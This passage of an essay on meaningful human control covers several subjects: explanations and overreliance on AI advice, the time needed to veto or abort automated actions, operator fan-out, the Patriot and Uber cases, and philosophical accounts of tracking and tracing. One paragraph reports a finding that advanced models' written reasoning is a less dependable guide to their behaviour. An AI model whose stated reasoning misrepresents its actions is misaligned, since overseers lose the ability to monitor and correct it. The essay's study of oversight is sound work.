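Many researchers have hoped that software could give people the understanding they lack by explaining its recommendations. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people made better decisions when the AI explained itself. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together about 75%. The explanations could have raised people's scores simply by persuading them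 to defer to the more accurate AI.

To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences behind the answer. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments, including arguments for wrong answers.

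On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most common type of explanation reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, explaining only its chosen answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT but raised it on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could already see the AI's mistakes there for themselves.

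These explanations predate modern chatbots, and a recent experiment had more encouraging results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with one of four kinds of help: the AI's prediction alone, predicted probabilities, an explanation written by an expert, or an explanation written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

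| Help from the AI | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the LLM's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The figures in each row fit an AI that was right on 60% of the questions, so only the people with LLM explanations did better than they would have by copying it every time. Even they failed to recover from more than half of its errors. The effect size implies a small sample, of perhaps 80 to 90 people. The LSAT is also an unusually favourable test because everything a reader needs to check the argument is on the page, whereas the clerk can't tell from a well-written paragraph whether the main road was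 open.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) helps to explain the mixed results by pointing out that an explanation can help people predict how a model will behave on other inputs without helping them judge whether the answer in front of them is correct. The paper cites 2025 experiments by Kim and others and by Steyvers and others, in which explanations again made people more likely to agree with an answer whether or not it was correct. It concludes that making errors easier to spot requires outside information suited to the subject. The clerk likewise needs the trip records more than a longer account of the score.

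An explanation may also misrepresent how the AI reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests and reports that the reasoning the most advanced AI models write out as they work is becoming a less dependable guide to what they do.

A simpler aid is for the system to state how uncertain it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several experiments in which this helped people identify unreliable advice or made them less likely to rely on the AI too much. It works only if the stated confidence reflects how likely the system is to be wrong. The researchers in the beer-review experiment had to correct their model's confidence scores before showing them to anyone.

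Developers can also link each answer to its evidence, as some search engines do with their AI summaries. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, notes that such links can reduce overreliance but few people open them during a task. A clerk with twenty seconds per driver would have little chance to read the trip records even if each answer linked to them.

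## Intervention capacity, or the power to stop or change an action in time

A commander who learns that a school bus has stopped beside a targeted radar needs a way to keep the munition from striking the radar. An overseer has the capacity to intervene only if they have a working way to stop or change the action, enough time to use it, and the authority to use it without penalty.

An operator can lack the means, the time or the authority to intervene while having the other two. If the enemy jams the radio link, the munition's crew may have the time and authority to stop it but not the means. If the link works but the munition dives and strikes within four seconds of picking up a signal, they have the means but not enough time. The ride-hailing clerk has a "reject" button and, on a slow day, plenty of time. But if the company cuts the bonus of any clerk who rejects more than one flag in fifty,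 the clerk will soon learn not to use the button.

### Veto, abort, correction and reversal

A veto stops an action before it starts, and an abort stops it while it is under way. A correction changes the action without stopping it, and a reversal undoes it afterwards.

| Intervention | Loitering munition | Dismissal platform |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuse permission to dive | Reject the flag |
| Abort | Break off the dive | Cancel the closure during the notice period |
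| Correction | Divert the munition to another radar | Replace the closure with a warning |
| Reversal | None | Reopen the account and repay lost earnings |

The ability to reverse an action can make up for the lack of a veto. If a company reopened drivers' wrongly closed accounts within an hour, a mistake would do little harm even if nobody had checked the case first. Nobody can reverse an explosion, so all human control over it has to come beforehand. Many acts are only partly reversible. A driver who gets his account back after a month can recover his earnings, but perhaps not the flat he lost because he couldn't pay the rent.

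Stopping isn't always the safe choice. If a crew aborts an interceptor and the incoming missile turns out to be real, the people the crew was protecting may die.

### The time condition

An overseer can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < time left before the harm is irreversible

Suppose a ship's crew want to destroy any incoming missile while it is still 9 km away, and their interceptor takes 15 seconds to fly that far. The radar picks up something 22.5 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second. It will be 9 km away in 45 seconds, so the interceptor must leave within 30. The officer in charge needs 4 seconds to notice the alarm, 15 to check the object's height, course and transponder, 6 to decide, and 2 for the launch command to take effect. These steps take 27 seconds, so the officer can approve the launch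 with three seconds to spare.

If the object flies so low that the radar first detects it at 16.5 km, the interceptor must leave within 10 seconds. The officer can't approve or veto a launch that quickly, so the crew have set the system to fire by itself. Suppose the object is a friendly jet. The officer's last chance is to abort the interceptor before it reaches the jet, 25 seconds after detection, but the officer needs 27 seconds to do so. With enough practice to make the checks in 12 seconds instead of 15, the officer could save the jet.

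An automated dismissal allows far more time, but the overseer can still run out. Suppose the platform closes an account seven days after notifying the driver. The driver takes a day to object, and a reviewer sees the objection three days later. The reviewer needs two days to get the trip records and 20 minutes to decide, and the software takes another day to process the change. The account therefore closes 20 minutes before the reviewer's decision takes effect.

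The company could solve this by suspending the closure as soon as the driver objects, whereas the ship's officer can't pause a missile. The real deadline may also be later than day seven. If the driver's rent is due on day twelve, reopening the account on day eight and repaying the lost earnings might prevent lasting harm. That would be too late for a driver who buys food with each day's earnings.

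### How many machines one person can supervise

The time condition becomes harder to meet when one person supervises several machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced "fan-out", an estimate of how many robots a person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. The formula is:

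fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, it takes up 20 seconds in every 80, or a quarter of the operator's time. One operator can therefore handle four drones.

With four drones, the operator is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Three drones would keep the operator busy 75% of the time, so by that standard the limit is two.

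The formula also assumes that the drones are alike and independent, that the operator notices at once when one needs help, and that they never need help at the same time. If all four need help at once, the second waits 20 seconds, the third 40 and the fourth 60. Suppose all four are about to fire and the operator has 30 seconds to veto them. The operator finishes checking the first drone after 20 seconds and would finish the second after 40, so three of the four fire before the operator has finished checking them.

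Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. If the average wait is 20 seconds, fan-out falls to 60/(20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5, which means one person can control only two drones. They tested the effect of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, using one of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed themselves and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

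The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, occurred when a person hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Delays averaged 35 seconds when a drone had to wait while the person dealt with another. People can't use a veto in time if they haven't noticed that it's needed. Including the delays reduced the predicted number of drones per person by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% even in the most automated version, where people still had to judge whether each shot was appropriate and reroute drones when plans changed. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version.

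Interaction time is likely to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, point out that the person must first work out which robot needs help and recall what it was doing, then solve the problem and give a command. More robots make the first two steps slower. An employer who measured fan-out with two drones and used the result to plan for ten would probably assign too many drones to each operator.

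Counting completed tasks can hide this loss of control. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused the simulation to ask how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop next. The pilots' average score on these questions fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen, while the number of inspection points covered rose from about 198 to 382 and then 482. A manager who looked only at coverage would choose fifteen drones, but one pilot said he would fly that many only in a simulator.

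One person can direct many more machines by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports field exercises in which one person did so, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. According to Oregon State University, the commanders chose a "play" for the swarm to carry out, as a quarterback does in American football. Fan-out describes this arrangement poorly because nobody attends to each robot in turn. A commander who used an armed swarm this way might be able to call off the whole attack but couldn't examine every strike. American civil rules, by contrast, allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026) notes.

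### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the ground-based Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly jets within two weeks, killing three airmen.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, says engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. This design gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. That suited Safeguard, but Patriot's crews worked in lower, more crowded skies, where it was easier to mistake one object for another.

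The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Both men on board the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

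The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found many contributing causes:

- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted friend-or-foe check.
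- Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, although the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

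The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have held fire and had about a minute to do so, but their training and information gave them little reason to wait.

The ministry's summary leaves out which mode the battery was in. It calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but this refers to its separation from headquarters. Its description of a crew deciding whether to fire seems to fit semi-automatic mode, but Hawley blames both shootings on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic".

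After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Patriot showed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the track was false and came from radar interference. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, had been flying back to his aircraft carrier.

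Once a launcher was ready, nobody had to approve the shot. To prevent it, someone had to realise what was happening and intervene. Hawley doesn't say how many seconds the crews had to do this.

The official findings put more blame on the operators. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that people at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found breaches of standard launch procedures, which the public summary didn't explain. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he accused the board of hindsight. His objection is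 persuasive on the training, but the order to ready the launchers was a separate mistake, since the director either didn't know or had forgotten that it would make the system fire.

The Defense Science Board found that the friend-or-foe system worked very badly, air defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's procedures and software didn't suit the war. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but its crews engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board called for more operator control over major actions.

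Moving authority to someone farther away adds time to every decision, so more human control could also make decisions come too late. After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. The rule protected friendly aircraft but left Patriot largely unable to defend against missiles, though no more came.

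People can fail to stop an action even when they have time. In December 2024, an American warship shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Both crew members survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigation's finding that the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing.

### Whether a veto without time is control

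Critics object that a veto nobody has time to use only looks like control. It may make matters worse, because an organisation can blame the person who had the veto. This worry inspired the title of *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems that covers the Patriot shootings.

Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer, imagines a case in an article for the Modern War Institute. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and calculates that it will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking, and with one second left, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants.

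The operator had a veto but not enough time to reach a decision. Six people died because the drone was allowed to fire without an answer. If the designers had required approval before firing, the operator would have lost the target, but the six people would have lived. Requiring approval is the safer default when the action does irreversible harm and waiting doesn't. It isn't clearly safer for the ship in the earlier example, where a real missile could get through if the operator didn't answer in time.

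In reply to the objection, Trabucco argues that designers also exercise control when they set the bounds of a system's behaviour, as do planners when they decide where to use it. A limit set beforehand works like an early veto. A planner who forbids all strikes within two kilometres of a town has vetoed every strike there, perhaps days in advance and with time to think. For this to work, the limit must take effect without further human action, and the machine must be able to detect when it applies.

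The Tornado case supports this reply. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have limited the type of target. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would limit where crews could fire. Staff could have worked out both before the war, and either might have saved the Tornado without anyone having to recognise it within a minute. One weakness of limits set beforehand is that someone can remove them without understanding the effect, as the tactical director did in the F/A-18 case by taking the launchers off standby.

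Limits also can't cover events that nobody foresaw. If a bus breaks down beside the munition's target, the limits on time, area and type of radar won't stop the dive. Cutting the flight from two hours to twenty minutes would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a bus would have less time to arrive. Limits reduce how often people need to intervene, but someone still has to be watching to respond to an unforeseen event.

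Some proposals require both limits on how a weapon is used and the ability to intervene during its use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons, together with human supervision, timely intervention and a way to deactivate them. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* says the limits on duration, area and scale should help people exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* says earlier human input can't replace control while a weapon is in use, and suggests that some weapons may have to operate at human speed.

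Limiting the number of decisions a system makes can also give an overseer time to veto them. In a seven-hour day, the ride-hailing clerk can review 1,260 flags at 20 seconds each, or 42 at ten minutes each. If the clerk needs ten minutes to read the trip records and hear from the driver, the company can cap the software at 42 flags per clerk per day. As long as no account closes before the clerk reviews it, a software fault that flags a thousand drivers overnight would create a backlog rather than close a thousand accounts.

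## Control through human reasons and traceable responsibility

A commander who sends a munition over empty desert for two hours with no radio link can neither start nor stop the individual strikes. Many people would still say that the commander controls what the munition does there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain how this could be true in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a system can be under meaningful human control while nobody is watching it, provided it responds to the relevant human reasons ("tracking") and its behaviour can be traced back to a person with the right understanding ("tracing").

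### Guidance control

The account comes from the debate about free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how much control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. Their answer, "guidance control", has two parts. The process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons, so that in a fair range of situations the person would notice a strong reason to do otherwise and act on it. The process must also be the person's own, which means the person accepts that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them.

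Suppose a man with a severe fear of open spaces sees someone hurt in the street. He knows he should help, but his phobia keeps him indoors however strong the reason to go out, so he lacks guidance control. A brainwashed woman might respond well to reasons, but somebody else planted the process by which she decides. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has neither excuse. He chose the method knowing that it was random, so he is responsible for the result.

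Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines by treating the munition or the fraud software as part of the process through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza don't think responsibility requires a special human power to escape ordinary causes, so it doesn't automatically end when a machine takes over a step. Responsibility depends on whether the whole process, including both people and machines, still responds to reasons and still belongs to someone.

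### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks a fact if it would respond differently were the fact different. For a weapon that must avoid children, this means:

- if children were at the target, the system would register them;
- if no children were there, it would not register any.

The system must detect the children and also act on their presence as a reason to hold fire. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls these two requirements world-tracking and reason-tracking.

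The munition in the running example fails both conditions over a town. It detects radar signals and would dive even if two school buses stood beside the antenna. But the conditions apply to the whole system, including the people who plan the flight. If the planners checked the desert for civilians and would have cancelled the launch had they found any, the system responds to the presence of civilians even though the munition can't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that if a car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers could improve the car or give it a separate lane.

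High accuracy doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies without fail. It relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The fraud software may similarly respond to long detours instead of fraud. It would then flag a driver who went around a flood, so the platform tracks that driver's innocence only if the clerk has the records and time to notice the mistake.

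The theory doesn't require perfection. People have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, so two people could accept the whole theory and still disagree about whether a munition that fails to recognize one civilian in a thousand is under control.

### Tracing

Philosophers use "tracing" to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he couldn't control the car at the time. His responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to systems that involve many people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

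Because one person must have both kinds of understanding, a system fails the condition if they are split between people. Suppose the engineers at the ride-hailing company know that the fraud score doesn't account for road closures, but think the clerk is responsible for dismissals. The clerk accepts that responsibility but believes the score accounts for everything. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the platform fails the condition. A commander who has seen separate test results for desert and town, and who expects to answer for the strikes, would satisfy it.

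People can also lose the ability to do their duty because of a system they agreed to use. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that take over in split-second emergencies, but the pilot sometimes ought to override them. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot must find out before the flight, personally or through inspectors, whether the system will allow this. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a later collision they were powerless to prevent. If the pilot reasonably relied on a careless inspector, responsibility traces back to the inspector. Designers must make such checks possible.

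Making commanders responsible for a weapon by rule doesn't ensure that they understand it. The military lawyer Mark Roorda argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control, because a commander who followed them would use the weapons only where they behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody needs to approve each strike, but they doubt that commanders could judge everything the procedures would require them to, including whether an enemy could tamper with the software.

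### From a driver's intentions to a society's values

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons are "relevant". In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. An intention to brake now is "proximal", while a plan to get home safely is more "distal" because it is broader and usually formed earlier. A society's norms and values, including its traffic laws, are more distal still.

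Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S, steering itself in "Autopilot" mode, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The driver, who had ignored several warnings to take the wheel, died. The car responded well to his proximal intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked, but it didn't respond to his plan to arrive safely. It couldn't detect the lorry, and its designers hadn't made it slow down and pull over when a driver stopped responding. They conclude that more automation could have given the driver more meaningful control.

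They offer two simple rules for a future car. It should act on a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and among the remaining reasons it should act on the most proximal. In one of their stories, John comes upon a crash while driving home late. He knows he has a duty to help but wants to go home. His car disables the pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out, because his society's duty of rescue ranks above his plan. They don't recommend such a car, and other rules could give more weight to the driver's freedom.

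Distal reasons are a particular difficulty with AI agents. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It could follow every immediate instruction and still reveal unpublished work to a journalist. A human secretary would learn the norm of confidentiality from training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that the researcher must write down such commitments before the agent starts, along with the conditions under which it must stop and ask.

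### Whose reasons count

The scale ranks reasons by distance, but two people's reasons can conflict at the same distance. The ride-hailing company plans to cut its losses from fraud cheaply, and the driver plans to pay the rent. Both are plans, so the two rules don't determine which should prevail. A law against unfair dismissal would settle the conflict, because it is more distal than either plan. Where no such law exists, the company will probably build the software around its own plan. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2023) finds the same tension in software that scores video interviews. An employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves.

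Civilians beside a radar are in a weaker position because they neither design nor use the munition. Their interest in staying alive affects the munition only if a commander cares about their survival or is legally required to act as if he or she did.

Suppose a commander seeks an advantage by using a weapon that she knows can't comply with the law of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants and the resulting crime traces clearly to her. That is sensible if the purpose of control is to keep someone responsible, but it does nothing to protect civilians. The same weapon would fail under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, because it follows the commander's plan even though the plan breaks the law. Whether the weapon counts as controlled depends on a prior moral judgement about whose reasons are relevant,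 which both papers leave to others.

### Reasons people have and reasons they think they have

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet has a motivating reason, but she has no normative reason if it isn't going to rain.

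Suppose the manager of the ride-hailing platform wants to remove fraudsters and believes that long detours prove fraud. Software that closes the flood-day driver's account then tracks the manager's motivating reasons, but it does not respond to the flood, which is a normative reason to leave the account open.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons. Theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's explain why a drug addict may lack control over taking the drug. The addict responds to motivating reasons, namely a desire for the drug and a belief that it will satisfy the desire. But the addict can't respond to normative reasons, such as the facts that count against taking the drug. An account of machines that relies on these theories for its credibility should require machines to respond to normative reasons too.

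His repair causes a new problem, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also use tracking to work out who is in control, by asking whose reasons the system follows. That works for beliefs and desires, which always belong to somebody, but not for facts if, as classical utilitarians hold, everyone has the same moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. The driver's innocence would then be a reason for the manager, the clerk and the engineer alike, so tracking it wouldn't show which of them was in control.

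Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters of the account could reject every moral theory on which all reasons are shared. They could return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the condition. Or they could use tracking only to judge how a system behaves, and rely on tracing alone to determine who is responsible. He prefers the last, and it seems the best choice, since the first would leave engineers waiting for philosophers to refute utilitarianism. It also leads to a more natural verdict on the unlawful attack, which is that the weapon fails the tracking condition because it ignores the civilians, and the commander is still guilty.

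### From conditions to design

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group that included engineers, designers and philosophers at Delft, proposed four properties that developers could build into a system and inspect. These would apply to the dismissal platform as follows.

1. **A moral operational design domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. Developers should also state where a system ought to operate. The platform's software can score a driver who worked through a flood, but perhaps it shouldn't.
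2. **Compatible representations.** People and software need matching models of the task and of each other's limits. If "fraud" means deliberate deception to the clerk and an unusual route to the software, the two are answering different questions.
3. **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A clerk without the trip records lacks the ability.
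4. **Links between the system's actions and human decisions.** The manager who sets the fraud threshold should know at the time that he or she is responsible for its effects. When an account closes, an investigator should be able to find out who set the threshold.

The last property requires records as well as understanding, so it goes beyond the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge.

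Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to generalise the account by combining ideas from defence, automated driving and healthcare. The framework starts with the technology and its user, then adds designers and trainers, and finally regulators and society. Its main addition is change over time, since users can learn from experience, and designers can issue updates or regulators can change the rules after seeing how the system performs. Calvert also adds redundancy, which the earlier theory left out. For example, a remote supervisor can step in when the user fails.

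The framework helps identify people whom a focus on the operator alone would miss. It helps less with tracking, which Calvert admits is harder to capture because people must first define and validate the reasons for each system. Researchers have begun to look for measures. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how people drive partially automated cars with questionnaires about the control they experience. A questionnaire alone could mislead, since the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash may have felt safe.

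### A well-behaved machine that nobody controls

A hypothetical munition identifies every civilian, takes every relevant fact into account and holds fire whenever a conscientious officer would, but nobody understands how it does this or expects to answer for what it does. It tracks human reasons very well, yet it seems odd to say that humans control it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree, because they consider tracking only one of two necessary conditions. They compare such a system to a brainwashed person, who responds to reasons that aren't their own. In their view, tracing, the second condition, does more than identify a culprit. It also ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, which would matter if the munition met a situation it couldn't handle.

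The reply succeeds, but it shows how much depends on tracing. If Veluwenkamp is right that the munition must respond to facts and not to anyone's wishes, then meeting the tracking condition means that it behaves well, and only tracing makes the control human. Yet the tracing condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it, requires a person to understand the system and their responsibility for it without explicitly requiring that they be able to change what it does. An engineer who fully understood the munition and accepted responsibility for it might satisfy the condition despite having retired ten years ago.

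### The moral crumple zone

Tracing can therefore lead to someone who could not have prevented the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the systems that had confused them.

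On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, and the car hit her at about 39 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

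| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier path each time |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision but held back braking for one second, a delay meant to prevent false alarms |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road |
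| 0.2 | An alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The software's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone had been streaming a television show, but her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and a failure to address the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that rarely fails. Months earlier, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision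 to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez could have done something. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. But a driver who relied on the alarm would have had a fifth of a second, too little for anyone to brake. The company had designed the alarm, chosen the delay, removed the second crew member and rarely checked what its drivers were doing. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone applies to the rest, because only she was held criminally responsible.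 The clerk with twenty seconds per driver and no trip records is a purer example.

Supporters of tracing can answer by requiring that the responsible person have power as well as understanding. The third property proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues does this, and they propose it explicitly to stop organisations from using people as scapegoats. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, draws on their work in advising companies to assign responsibility only where control exists, though it says no strong evidence yet supports the practice. Under this rule, Vasquez would be responsible for watching the road in the Tempe case, and Uber's managers for the alarm and the size of the crew.

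Baum and colleagues argue that a person who set an AI agent to work must explain and respond to what it did, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. By that standard, Uber's managers were obliged to account for the crash whether or not a prosecutor could prove a crime. Anyone who never had such an opportunity would not have to answer for the harm.

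Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the problem is machines that carry an unacceptable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe a "control gap" between the causal control an agent exercises and the control it morally ought to have. This moves attention from punishing someone after a crash to changing the system before the next one. After Herzberg's death, Uber removed the one-second delay, put two people back in each car and began monitoring its safety drivers in real time.

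## How the criteria conflict and how they can be combined

The changes Uber made after Herzberg's death strengthened several parts of control at once. But overseers have limited time, so an organisation can often strengthen one part only by weakening another. The ride-hailing clerk who approves 1,260 flags in a seven-hour day starts every dismissal but understands almost none of them. If the software instead closed the 1,200 clearest cases by itself and sent the clerk the remaining 60, the clerk would have seven minutes for each of those drivers, but nobody would look at the other 1,200 cases.

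Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest this kind of preselection to help people know more about the cases they do review. Anyone who thinks a person must decide on every driver would reject it. To choose between the two arrangements, the company needs a view on how to combine the criteria.

### Accounts that combine criteria

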